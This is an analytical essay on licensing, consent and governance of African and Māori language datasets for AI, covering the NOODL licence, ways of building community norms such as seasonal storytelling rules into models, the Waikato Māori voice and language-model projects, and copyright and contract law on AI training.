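Lilian Wanzare, who led the work at Maseno, combined data collection with workshops in which people involved in creating the dataset helped design the rules for sharing it. Tarkowski reports that these participants decided to adopt NOODL. CIPIT and Maseno taught community representatives about intellectual property and how licences differ, and everyone who recorded sentences learned, before consenting, which licence would apply.

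This is better than what usually happens. Okorie asked workshop participants to pick a licence for an imaginary dataset and found that many people in the field used open licences without fully understanding them. If researchers choose CC0 out of habit, a farmer who signs a form that mentions it has hardly given informed consent.

However, CIPIT had helped write one of the licences on offer, so it was not a neutral teacher. The participants may well have preferred NOODL anyway, but a workshop run by people with no stake in the answer would be better evidence. Only about one Dholuo speaker in 80,000 took part. Nearly half of the participants were under 30 and none was over 59, so the group left out older speakers, who probably know the most stories in a language with a rich oral tradition.

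Their youth matters less here than it would for an archive of clan histories, because the contributors read out prepared sentences, as Te Hiku's 2,500 readers did. In this case the sentences covered subjects such as farming, health care and the news.

### Thirteen datasets and their extra rules

By April 2026, at least 13 datasets on Mozilla Data Collective, the platform that hosts DhoNam, carried the NOODL licence, although Tarkowski's report, published that month, described it as a single licence applied to a single dataset. The earliest of the 13, a set of words and sentences in Basaa, a language of Cameroon, was released on 1 December 2025, before DhoNam on 20 December. Eleven of the datasets come from Cameroon, one from Kenya and one from Uganda. More were still being released at the end of March, so the total is probably higher now.

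Adoption is narrower than the total of 13 datasets suggests. The Institute of African Digital Humanities published at least nine of them. Most of its datasets are small, with a few hundred clips of one speaker reading from a questionnaire for a linguistic atlas. The Ugandan entry, Mozilla Data Collective's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), has more than 350 clips of public radio, all in English. DhoNam is the only one of the 13 known to have come from workshops where contributors chose the licence.

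At least eight of the Cameroonian datasets also have rules that restrict much of what NOODL allows. Mozilla Data Collective's *Basaa-ALCAM-MultimodalDataset* (2025) requires explicit permission for generative AI, copying, modification and derivative works, and asks all users to email the owner before they start. Several later datasets are for research only. A start-up in Nairobi would get almost no benefit from being in a developing country, because it would need permission for the same things as a company in California.

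Some of the added rules don't fit the data they cover. Mozilla Data Collective's *Bulu-TTS-Dataset 1.0* (2026) contains a little over three hours of one man reading from a classic Bulu novel. Its stated purpose is to train text-to-speech software, but users may not train models that imitate the speaker. A model trained on one man's voice will normally sound like him, so the rule seems to forbid the dataset's main use. The owner might grant permission to anyone who asked, but developers can't tell from the terms what is allowed, which makes the rule hard to follow.

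### Dividing users in other ways

During consultation on NOODL, people at Lelapa AI, an African research lab, argued that the World Bank's line was in the wrong place because power is also unequal among developing countries. The lab later wrote its own licence, Esethu, which was inspired by NOODL but separates users in Africa from everyone else.

Both licences give Kenyan companies easier terms than American ones, but they differ over users in developing countries outside Africa. A large Indian software firm and a poorly funded Bolivian university both get NOODL's easier terms but count as outsiders under Esethu. Esethu gives African developers more of a head start but sacrifices solidarity with other places whose languages have the same problem.

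Licences can also distinguish between users by purpose. NaijaVoices, a Nigerian speech project, lets anyone in any country use its recordings for study, teaching or personal projects. Under Mozilla Data Collective's *Everyday Interactions in Ibọnọ and Obolo Languages*, commercial users must get a waiver from the project. These terms are more lenient than NOODL's for a student in Warsaw but stricter for a start-up in Lagos, although NaijaVoices can give the start-up a waiver on easy terms.

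### Mozilla Data Collective and Common Voice

Mozilla Data Collective is a platform, run by the Mozilla Foundation, where communities and other owners can share datasets on terms they choose. It had more than 470 datasets by April 2026. Owners can use a standard licence or write their own, open a dataset to everyone or only to certain kinds of user, and ask for payment, recognition or something else in exchange. Access is gated, which means people can download data only after the platform authenticates them and they accept the terms in a binding contract.

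Most owners do not seem to want an unusual licence. Of the 12 datasets on the platform's home page that month, ten had a standard Creative Commons or software licence, one was in the public domain and one used NOODL. The Creative Commons datasets included a word list in Torwali, from northern Pakistan, whose licence allows commercial use, and a Saraiki newspaper collection whose licence prohibits it. The 13 known NOODL datasets make up about 3% of all datasets on the platform.

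Mozilla also runs Common Voice, a much older project in which volunteers read sentences aloud to build speech collections in many languages. In October 2025 Mozilla moved Common Voice downloads to Mozilla Data Collective, so users now need an account. The licence did not change. Mozilla Data Collective's Igbo page, *Common Voice Scripted Speech 24.0*, still lists the recordings under CC0, and anyone who downloads them agrees not to try to identify the speakers.

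Mozilla therefore gained some control over access to the Igbo recordings but almost none over their use. It can see who downloads them and can refuse someone an account. But CC0 lets a company that has downloaded them train a commercial model on them, charge Igbo speakers for it and give nothing back. The company may also post a copy elsewhere for people who have no account. Mozilla could not fix this by putting NOODL on the old recordings, because their contributors have already given up the rights that a new licence would depend on.

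Openly licensed collections like this one also limit what a community can charge. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces a large set of African speech data that includes Dholuo and is free to download under an open licence. The Californian company could use that instead of negotiating with Maseno. It could also pay people to record new speech, as Lionbridge could after Te Hiku refused it, and recording 51 hours would be cheap. Maseno's recordings may be better or cover different dialects, which would justify a higher price, but a company that finds the price too high can easily get data elsewhere.

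Mozilla has an interest in how this debate turns out. It runs the platform, and its foundation supported the creation of DhoNam, helped fund Okorie and Omino's work and commissioned Tarkowski's report. Meta, one of the companies whose advantages the licence is meant to offset, also funded Okorie and Omino's work. The main accounts of NOODL so far come from people with some connection to the project. That doesn't make the accounts wrong, and Tarkowski criticises the licence quite freely.

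### Does conditional sharing enclose the commons?

Advocates of open data were among the first to object to NOODL. They feared it would enclose the commons, as English landowners once fenced off shared fields. Open licences are useful in large part because they give everyone the same permission without negotiation. If each community sets its own conditions, a developer who wants to combine data in 30 languages may have to read 30 sets of terms and write to 30 owners.

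Tarkowski replies that NOODL is neither proprietary nor closed, because it is a public document with attribution and share-alike terms and because people in most countries can use the data without asking permission. Omino reports that the communities she works with want to share, but believe that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". She finds it odd that companies in rich countries fiercely guard their own assets while their governments and funders expect data from the poorest countries to be free.

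The comparison with English fields is weak for a new dataset. Villagers lost land they already used, but nobody had any right to DhoNam before its speakers recorded it, and they might not have recorded it without some control. The objection is stronger where a grant would otherwise have paid for a CC0 release, because a conditional licence then takes something from the public, including teachers and hobbyists in rich countries who would never have competed with anyone in Nairobi.

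Share-alike terms can conflict when datasets are combined. Suppose the start-up merges DhoNam with another Dholuo collection whose Creative Commons licence is also share-alike. DhoNam's licence requires the merged set to carry NOODL or something similar, while the other requires a Creative Commons licence. The start-up probably can't publish the result without permission from one of the owners. Okorie and Omino accept that another licence adds to the confusion and call for tools that check which licences are compatible. Such tools would help users find the conflict sooner but wouldn't resolve it.

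Conditions can also deter small users more than large ones. If agreeing on a benefit takes $2,000 of staff time, a company that expects to earn $1 million will hardly notice, but a graduate student will choose to work on another language. The licence would then exclude the student but not the company it was designed to restrain. Its supporters answer that it requires contact deliberately, to make users aware of speakers they would otherwise treat as a source of data. Benefits also don't have to be money, so the student could offer to correct transcripts. That is a fair answer if someone at Maseno has time to reply to her. Tarkowski warns that the licence needs a trusted institution to manage it and that the benefit-sharing system still lacks detail and examples.

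The hardest objection to answer seems to be that geography is a poor guide to need. China was not on the World Bank's high-income list when Tarkowski wrote, so its largest AI companies could use DhoNam without giving anything back, while a two-person charity in Portugal could not. If China joined the list, its companies would still have five years before they became liable. The licence also gives a major bank in Kenya the same terms as a student there.

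Okorie and Omino say geography is only one option and suggest that different kinds of data, such as health records and speech, may need different tests. But sorting licences by the kind of data would still leave the Chinese company and the Portuguese charity in the wrong categories. A limit based on a user's revenue or computing budget would address the original complaint more directly. It would be harder to check than a user's country, though, because a company can move its work to a small subsidiary and few firms publish what they spend on chips.

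A narrower proposal of theirs avoids most of these difficulties. They want funders to let grantees choose from a range of licences instead of requiring a particular one. A funder can agree to that without believing that NOODL divides users in the right way, and speakers who want their language in as many products as possible could still choose CC0.

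## How can a community's norms be built into a model?

NOODL covers credit, sharing and benefits, and Te Hiku Media's licences mostly list forbidden uses, but neither has much about what a model should say. A company could meet every term of NOODL and still build a chatbot that tells a child the wrong story for the time of year. A community that cares about this has to turn a norm, which its members may never have written down, into something that changes the model's output.

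### One rule, five routes

Several peoples of North America tell certain stories only in winter. Suppose one of these peoples wants a chatbot in its language to follow this rule. The chatbot may tell the stories in January, but in July it should explain that they are told only in winter and offer something else. Whoever builds it needs a list of the stories, a way to recognise indirect requests for them, and a way to give the model the date.

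The community could leave the winter stories out of the training data, so that a model trained only on its collection can't tell them. This takes little work for people building their own small model, since someone only has to sort the texts, but the model won't be able to tell the stories in winter either, when telling them is allowed. A chatbot that can hold a conversation also usually starts from a general model trained on web text, which may include an anthropologist's old transcription of the stories. To control that text, the community would have to train a large model from scratch. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato study of language models that run on local machines, notes that Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 chips, which cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, or at least $400 million for the chips alone. Leaving the stories out also doesn't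 stop a user who has one from pasting it into the chat.

Fine-tuning on members' judgments can teach the model the seasonal condition. Elders see two replies to the same request, one that tells the story and one that explains why it must wait. They choose the second if the request is dated July and the first if it is dated January. A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let *a* be how much the log-probability of the chosen reply has risen since training began, and *b* the same figure for the rejected reply. The penalty is

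−log σ(β(*a* − *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

and β is a constant that the developer sets. At the start *a* and *b* are both zero, so the penalty is 0.69. When β(*a* − *b*) reaches 2, it has fallen to about 0.13. Training therefore moves the model towards the elders' choices without anyone having to write the rule down.

This takes access to the weights, or a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. Modest hardware can be enough, as the Waikato researchers trained models with about seven billion weights on a single graphics card. Elders' time is harder to get, since 1,000 pairs at two minutes each would take 33 hours. Later training can also undo the result. When the Waikato team trained a model called InternLM2 further on plain text, it lost its ability to chat. Anyone with the weights could erase the winter rule in much the same way, perhaps by accident.

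Elders could instead write a principle, such as "outside winter, prefer the reply that does not tell a winter story". In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, the model drafts replies, criticises them against written principles and rewrites them, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. The model then compares pairs of replies and picks the one that fits the principles better, which replaces most of the comparisons people would otherwise make. Writing the principle might take the elders only an afternoon, and any community member can read it and object to it. But the model applies it thousands of times with no elder present, and if the model can't tell which stories are winter stories, the principle will have little effect. The developer needs the same access to the model as for other fine-tuning, but more computing power, and later training can undo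 the result just as easily.

Retrieval requires no additional training. Software searches a collection of approved texts for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt, with an instruction to answer from them. The steward can tag each winter story and hide it from the search between the thaw and the first snow. The community needs to control only the collection and the software around the model, and it can change the rule in an afternoon. However, retrieval does not remove what the model already learned from the web. A user can also save a story in January and post it in July, or run the same model without the collection.

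The last route is a filter, a separate program that checks each reply before the user sees it. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 replies on a July day and 20 of them contain a winter story. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 19 stories and about 100 harmless replies. The wrongly blocked replies would soon annoy users. Whoever runs the server can add or adjust a filter without changing the weights, but someone with their own copy of the weights can run the model without it.

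| Route | Who needs access to what | Main cost | How a later user can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | The builder, to the whole collection before training | Sorting texts, plus enormous computing costs for a large general model | Paste in a missing story or train on it |
| Fine-tuning on judgments | The builder, to the weights or a fine-tuning service | Members' time | Fine-tune a copy again |
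| Written principles | The builder, to the weights and the training process | Computing power and a few meetings | Fine-tune a copy again |
| Retrieval | The steward, to approved texts and the surrounding software | Upkeep of the collection | Run the model without the collection |
| Filter | Whoever runs the server | Checking every reply, and blocking some harmless ones | Reword the request, or run a copy without the filter |

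For the winter rule, retrieval with a filter on a server that the community controls is probably the best choice, because ordinary software follows a calendar more reliably than a trained model. Training is better suited to norms that nobody can reduce to a list, such as how a young person should address an elder.

### Principles from the public

Collective Constitutional AI is the best-known attempt to let outsiders write a model's principles. Anthropic ran it in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology. They recruited a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults to use Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

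Polis sorts voters into groups that vote alike, and the organisers looked for statements that both groups supported. One way to score this is to multiply the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group has 900 voters and the other has 100. A statement supported by 95% of the large group and 20% of the small group has 87.5% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A statement with 70% support in each group scores 0.49. Ranking statements by this score prevents a large majority from simply outvoting a small group.

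The organisers turned the surviving statements into principles, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. The public's principles put more weight on impartiality and access for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one model on each set. The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes.

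The experiment showed that a model can be trained on ordinary people's principles without becoming worse. But Anthropic and its partner chose the sample, moderated the statements and wrote the final text, and the 1,000 participants had no way to amend it later. National consensus is also a poor way to find a small people's norms, because most Americans have never heard of a rule about winter stories and would have skipped a statement about it. The procedure is better suited to a tribe, which could use it among its own members.

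OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It had about 1,000 people in several countries rank model replies, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed the Spec in some places where the two differed. OpenAI itself decided which changes to accept.

More recently, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what community members value before anyone trains a model. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, they recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants chose situations they considered important and distinctive in their own culture, then stated which values should take priority in each and how a model should respond. Their answers to general questionnaires about values only weakly predicted these priorities. For example, someone who rates respect for parents highly on a questionnaire may still advise a friend not to take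 over the family business.

Yao and colleagues also warn against relying on choices between two replies, because a person may choose the more fluent reply over the one whose values they share. The elders may be judging the prose in their 1,000 pairs if the reply that tells the story is beautifully written and the one that declines is clumsy. Asking them why they made each choice would help, though it would take longer. The participants in the four countries were also limited in which situations they could choose, because a language model had screened the candidates before they saw them.

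### Can a model pick up norms from what people do?

Most communities have no budget for surveys, so several research groups have tried to infer norms from the votes and replies people already leave online.

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) presents a test of 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit communities. In its main task, a model reads a short profile of a community and a question, then picks which of about four replies the community liked best. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time and GPT-4o 39%, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

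GPT-4o did much better at the reverse task, identifying a community from how it had voted, and got 84% of these right. The sets of options differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but it seems a model can recognise a community's habits without being able to predict them.

Accuracy was also lower for communities with few subscribers. This is a problem for small languages, which will have even less text online than a minor Reddit forum. Models did better when given raw conversations instead of a summary, so part of the problem was too little information. The tested models are now old, and current ones may well do better. No model could score 100%, because votes on Reddit depend partly on who posted first.

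In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models capture a community's norms better through training than through a description. They used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, half from each community's top 5% by votes and half from the bottom 70%. They measured how often a model scores a highly voted comment above an ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Small models trained separately on each community averaged 0.74. General models given only instructions scored at most 0.62, even when they could see the community's description and the preceding comment. With basic instructions, general models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities valued, including in-jokes and personal stories.

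Goyal and colleagues conclude that a model needs training on the particular community, but their figures only partly support this. The same kind of model trained on all 15 communities together scored 0.73, so training a separate model for each community added only 0.01. Most of the benefit came from training on Reddit votes at all, and the 15 communities seem to like many of the same things. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and leaving out those between the 70th and 95th percentiles made the task easier than judging a real discussion.

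Neither study changes how a model writes. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, take that further step. Their method works as follows:

1. Convert every reply that a community has accepted into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings lie close together.
2. For a new question, find the 150 most similar past questions and the replies to them.
3. Score a candidate reply *x* by its average closeness to those replies. Each past reply *y* adds exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2*s*²), where *s* sets how quickly the contribution shrinks with distance.
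4. Treat the higher-scoring of two candidates as the one the community prefers, and train on such pairs with DPO.

The score does not require community members to judge anything. In seven Reddit communities where the votes were known, it picked the more popular reply 57% to 72% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% for a model trained on human preferences.

Gerard and Volkova then trained a small model on eating disorder support groups and on Russian-language communities that discuss a conflict. Three commercial models, which had been checked against human experts on 200 examples, judged the results. They preferred the new model to the untrained one in 72% to 81% of comparisons, but they preferred it to a model with ordinary fine-tuning on the same posts in only 54% to 58%. For the Reddit eating disorder group, this second figure is 53.8% in the results table, with a margin of error of 3.1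 points, but 58.8% in the text. If the table is right, the method barely beat ordinary fine-tuning for that group.

### Imitation and authority

Gerard and Volkova caution that a community's acceptance of a reply is not "normative endorsement or consent". Their method needs only a copy of what people wrote, so a company could train a model to sound like a tribe's members without asking any of them. Members might find the model convincing and still have no control over the replies it gives their children.

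A model imitates a community's norms if its replies resemble what members say or approve of. A community has authority over a model if its decisions change what the model does. A practical way to distinguish the two is to ask what would happen if the community changed its mind. If the elders decide that schools may now use the winter stories all year, a model under their authority will change once someone updates it. A model that imitates old transcripts will continue as before until enough new transcripts exist and its owner decides to retrain it.

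Imitation can produce the opposite of what a community wants. Suppose an archive holds forty winter stories, all recorded in January, with no dates in the transcripts. A model that learns from them will tell the stories well, but it will also tell them in July, because the transcripts don't show that people keep quiet about them for half the year. Elders might also use their authority to decide that no machine should tell these stories in any season, even though they tell them to one another all winter.

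A community can have full authority over a model that still imitates it poorly. For example, a tribe might own its model outright and approve every rule, but get a chatbot so clumsy that teenagers use a foreign one instead. Two projects at the University of Waikato in New Zealand illustrate the two sides of this problem, authority and imitation.

### The Waikato-Maniapoto voice

Te Hiku Media already had a synthetic Māori voice, but it spoke a northern dialect. The University of Waikato project outline *A new reo Maori AI Voice* raised the question of what would happen if the iwi of Waikato or Maniapoto wanted their own. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist from the region, and his master's student Kingsley Eng built one from recordings of Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher who agreed to be its voice.

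Katipa first read passages from books, which produced 4.5 hours of speech, according to the IEEE Spectrum article that Telkom University reposted. She then read a list of sentences and words, including very rare ones, from Keegan's brother Peter, a linguist. The cleaned recordings totalled 7 hours and 45 minutes, whereas developers usually recommend hundreds of hours.

Giving the model information about pronunciation helped to make up for the small amount of data. Vowel length changes meaning in Māori: *keke* is cake, *kēkē* is armpit and *kekē* is to creak. Eng got much better results when he converted the text into a description of its sounds, using rules adapted from a free program, than when he trained on plain letters. He tested three open-source designs and chose Piper, which can run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection.

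The synthetic voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. Engineers usually calculate this rate by having a speech recogniser transcribe the voice's output and counting the mistakes. It measures how clear the words are, and gives little information about whether they sound like Waikato speech. A professional evaluator rated naturalness and pronunciation separately during development.

Keegan and Eng also asked 68 fluent speakers to tell human clips from synthetic ones. The speakers were right 65% of the time. If half the clips were synthetic, guessing would give 50%, so 65% is what we would expect from listeners who could tell in 30% of cases and guessed in the rest (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65). Some listeners were Katipa's relatives, who would have found the task easier than most people.

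Under ordinary intellectual property rules the voice belongs to Katipa, but Keegan says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective, because her ancestors handed it down. He has therefore not released the model publicly. As of May 2026 he was discussing its guardianship with the three iwi to which Katipa belongs, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. If the iwi take it on, they will have the weights, and they could decide that the voice may read school lessons but not advertisements. They could enforce that as long as nobody else has a copy.

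Outside money made this possible. Google offered Keegan unsolicited funding, according to University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025). The company attached no conditions and claimed no ownership, and the money paid for Eng, Katipa and other language experts. A local firm, Catalyst IT, donated a year of hosting and computing power. The iwi will eventually need to cover the voice's running costs, which are low. In Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'*, Keegan describes the model as a template that other iwi could adapt.

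Google's Māori voice for Maps divides control differently. Tukaki (2026), in *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*, reported in July that the company had worked with Te Taura Whiri, the Māori Language Commission, on place names. The commission will at first be guardian of the Māori word list, and Google plans a wider group of custodians later, according to Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand*. Drivers will hear better pronunciation on a service that millions already use, and no iwi could offer that alone. But a guardian of the word list can correct how the voice says a town's name and still have no control over the voice itself.

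### Māori language models on local machines

Keegan's longer-term aim is a language model for each people, such as a Maniapoto model or a Tūhoe one. The Waikato study gives some idea of how hard this is. Its researchers tried to get useful Māori out of models that anyone can download, mostly on high-end consumer graphics cards, so that no data left the campus in Hamilton.

Fine-tuning went badly. The team had no good set of questions and answers in Māori, so it ran part of an English set through Google Translate and added theses, short encyclopedia entries and other text. A version of Llama 2 trained on this material wrote that the Treaty of Waitangi was between the governments of India and Asia, and answered a question about schools by repeating *momo* (type) over and over. InternLM2, which the team had retrained to chat, translated questions into English instead of answering them. An older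 model trained only on English text couldn't produce macrons, the lines over long vowels, and wrote *tngata* for *tāngata* (people).

The researchers then switched to retrieval, which left the models' weights unchanged. Most of the answers were still poor, and some models mainly replied that they didn't know. NeMo, a 12-billion-weight model from Mistral and Nvidia, gave answers that the researchers considered reasonable. The search step was partly at fault, because its software was designed for more common languages and had little Māori in its vocabulary. The researchers concluded that retrieval might be more successful than training, and recommended building a search tool for Māori.

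The study's closing summary is much more precise than its experiments allow. It reports that 78% of the models lacked macron support, 38% of Llama 2's outputs contained invented facts, NeMo reached 82% accuracy and the speech recogniser Whisper reached 96%. The body of the study gives no counts to support these figures. It describes tests of the smallest Llama 2 model, but the summary gives results for the largest. Only three printed answers support NeMo's 82%. Whisper's 96% may come from a single recording, for which it reported a 96% probability that the language was Māori, which doesn't measure transcription accuracy. One passage still contains an editing note with a question for Keegan about what the answers are like.

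The body does report one measured rate, a small classifier's accuracy of about 98% in telling machine-translated Māori from authentic text. A steward could use such a tool to keep bad translations out of a collection, although it tended to flag short sentences wrongly. The result also helps explain the failed fine-tuning, since the translated examples were plainly different from real Māori.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may be able to do more than its results show. ChatGPT and Claude already converse fluently in the standard Māori of schools and television. Keegan objects that their makers took the text without asking and that Māori don't own the output. He could probably get a better Maniapoto model today by fine-tuning a recent open-weight model, but that model would still have been trained on whatever its developer had taken from the web.

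### When the norm itself excludes people

Eating disorder groups are an awkward place to test a method that learns whatever a community accepts, because some encourage recovery while others have praised members for eating less. If the method worked as intended, a model trained on the second kind of group would learn to do the same. Gerard and Volkova, who worked with clinicians, list exclusion, manipulation and the amplification of bias among the method's risks. People who left a group because of its norms also contribute nothing to the data.

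Small language communities can have harmful norms too. A council might want its chatbot to tell a gay teenager that no such people exist in their culture, or to tell a woman who asks about divorce to go back to her husband's family. A chatbot can do particular damage because people ask it things they would not dare to ask a neighbour. If it is the only good one in their language, they can't easily use another.

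One proposed limit is international human rights law, which the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples already applies to Indigenous institutions. This law is widely recognized but too general to settle most questions about a chatbot's replies. Another proposed limit is a minimum standard set by the developer. Anthropic's constitution lets a business narrow what Claude will discuss, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so that they can ask elsewhere, and should direct them to emergency services when a life is at risk. Under these terms, a tribe that built on Claude could enforce its winter rule but could not use the model to hide from a frightened woman that help exists.

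A community can also protect its minorities when it chooses its norms. The Polis score would give little weight to a rule that most women or young people opposed, but only if they voted as a recognisable group and felt safe voting honestly. Yao and colleagues kept each participant's answers separate and found that covering only some subgroups shifted the estimate of what a culture values. A council could likewise publish how support for a norm varied by age and sex before anyone trained a model on it.

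The main argument against outside limits on a community's norms comes from history. Courts in Britain's African colonies applied customary law unless a judge found it repugnant to "natural justice", which gave British judges final authority over African custom. An American company that decides whether a tribe's norms are acceptable is in a similar position, and it has commercial reasons to reject unusual ones.

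That is a good reason to keep the limits few and publish them, but I don't think it is a reason to have none.

A user who is refused a story until winter only has to wait, but a user who is refused a shelter's phone number may die. The limits on a community's rules should prevent refusals of the second kind and lies about the user's own rights, and leave everything else to the community. These limits also depend on somebody controlling the server. Once the weights are public, a faction within the community can remove the protections for its members as easily as an outsider can remove the rule about winter stories.

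## Do these licences bind anyone in law?

Once a model's weights are public, the community that supplied the data can no longer cut off access to the model, so its rules matter only if people follow them voluntarily or a court enforces them. A data licence can rest on copyright or contract. Copyright binds everyone, including people who never saw the licence, but it protects only certain works, and a language isn't one of them. A contract can cover almost anything but binds only the people who agreed to it.

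Suppose a community puts a list of 5,000 words on its website with a notice that forbids commercial use. A programmer who copies the words into a spelling checker has probably not infringed copyright, because nobody owns the words. She may not have agreed to the notice's terms either, since courts are often reluctant to treat a visit to a web page as acceptance. If she had accepted the terms when opening an account, the community could sue her for breach of contract. But if she gave the list to a friend, the friend would normally have no obligation to the community.

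### What copyright protects

| Material | What copyright can protect | What anyone may still take |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of an elder's story | The recording itself, and the elder's own wording | The plot, the facts, the accent, and wording handed down from long ago |
| Transcript | The elder's own wording. A transcriber who types what she hears usually adds little of her own | The same things as from the recording |
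| Dictionary | Definitions, example sentences, and an original choice or order of entries | The words and their meanings |
| Word list | At most, an original choice or order of words | The words |

Hard work alone is usually not enough to earn copyright in a collection of data. In 1991 the US Supreme Court refused to protect an alphabetical telephone directory, whatever effort had gone into it. The EU gives people who invest in databases a separate right, but only if they are based in the EU, so it wouldn't help an archive in Kenya.

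Copyright in short professional texts can also be doubtful. Thomson Reuters sued the start-up Ross Intelligence for copying headnotes, brief summaries of points of law, from its Westlaw database. The trial judge thought it a "hard" question whether headnotes are original enough for copyright, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*. One-line dictionary definitions could raise the same question.

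The community also has to hold the rights. In many countries, only a copyright owner or someone with an exclusive licence can sue for infringement. If contributors still own their audio, as Te Hiku Media promises, thousands of them could each have a tiny claim while the steward has none, unless the consent form gives the steward an exclusive licence.

Many datasets have unclear rights from the start. In *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, Gordon and Madekufamba examined 249 African language-technology projects and rated 37% high risk. Unclear permissions, ambiguous licences and missing legal justifications often occurred together. A team that copied its text from a newspaper without permission cannot license the newspaper's rights to anyone else.

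### Following the data down a chain

Suppose a community records 100 hours of elders telling stories in their own words, and the elders transfer their copyright to the community. The community licenses the recordings and transcripts to a lab for use only in school software. The lab trains a model and publishes the weights under a licence with the same limit. A company then downloads the weights, fine-tunes them and sells the result to call centres.

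| Step | Does the community have a claim in contract? | Does it have a claim in copyright? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab trains a model for a purpose outside its licence | Yes, against the lab | Yes, unless an exception allows training |
| The lab publishes the weights | Yes, if its agreement forbids this | Only if the weights contain a copy of the stories |
| The company fine-tunes the weights | No, unless the lab's model licence gives it one | Only if the weights contain a copy of the stories |
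| The company sells its service | No, unless the lab's model licence gives it one | Only if the company supplies a copy, in the weights or in the service's replies |

A community's contract with a lab does not bind a company that uses the lab's model but never dealt with the community. The lab might be able to sue the company for breaching the model licence, but by then the lab may have run out of money, or may hope to work with the company. English and New Zealand law both allow a contract to give enforceable rights to someone who is not a party to it. A community can therefore insist that the lab name it in the model licence as entitled to enforce the limits.

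A contract can also specify what the lab keeps. McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that the lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from what systems learn through training and feedback, and describes contracts as the industry's workaround for allocating this learning. A community could likewise use a contract to forbid the lab to publish the weights of a model trained on the stories, or to train another model on that model's output, whether or not copyright covers either act.

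### Where developers need no permission

The copyright claims in this chain depend partly on where the training happens. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy "lawfully accessible" works for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. Rights holders can opt out (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026), and for public web pages they can do so with a machine-readable notice. A separate exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions has no opt-out.

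An archive with a web developer can add such a notice fairly easily, but this is much harder for a family whose stories are on a social media page, because the platform controls the code. The opt-out also can't protect a story too old for copyright, because there is no rights holder to exercise it.

Lawyers disagree about how much of AI training counts as mining. The European Copyright Society (2025) concluded that the exception could cover some training operations but not every stage of a model's life. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who proposes rulings to the EU's Court of Justice, considered a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). He advised that the exception generally allows training on protected works, according to the summary in CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He also thought the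 question hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

Szpunar took a stricter view of chatbots that fetch a news page and answer from it. Such an answer may infringe the publisher's rights if the chatbot got around a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still reuse the facts. This press publishers' right covers only publishers established in the EU, so Te Hiku Media's news service couldn't use it.

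Japan is more permissive. Since 2019 its Copyright Act has allowed people to use works for data analysis, and for other purposes that don't involve enjoying what the work expresses, unless this unreasonably harms the owner. Owners cannot opt out. Government guidance says that copying a database its owner sells for data analysis is an example of unreasonable harm. An archive that sells training licences may therefore have a better case in Japan than one that refuses everybody.

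Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act also allows copying for computational analysis, including by companies, if the developer has lawful access to the work. It voids any contract term that excludes or restricts this permission. A promise not to train on the stories would be the community's best protection in most countries, but it may be unenforceable against a lab in Singapore, so the community might have to withhold the recordings to prevent training.

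### Fair use in the United States

The United States has no specific exception for training. Its courts apply fair use, a defence that weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing copyright. They cite three trial court rulings from 2025 on whether training is fair use:

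- *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*: copying the headnotes was not fair use, mainly because Ross was developing a substitute for Westlaw.
- *Bartz v. Anthropic*: training a language model on books was fair use. Keeping a general library of pirated books was not, as Contreras (2026) notes, and the parties settled.
- *Kadrey v. Meta*: training was fair use, but the judge stressed that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. Contreras reads the ruling as meaning that such training usually isn't fair use.

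A company that copied Te Hiku's transcripts to build a rival Māori speech recogniser would resemble Ross, because it would compete with the source of its data. The judge in that case also counted harm to a possible market in training data for legal AI. The California judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases both refused to count lost fees for training data as harm. So it is unsettled whether an American court would count it as harm if a developer avoided paying a steward like Maseno.

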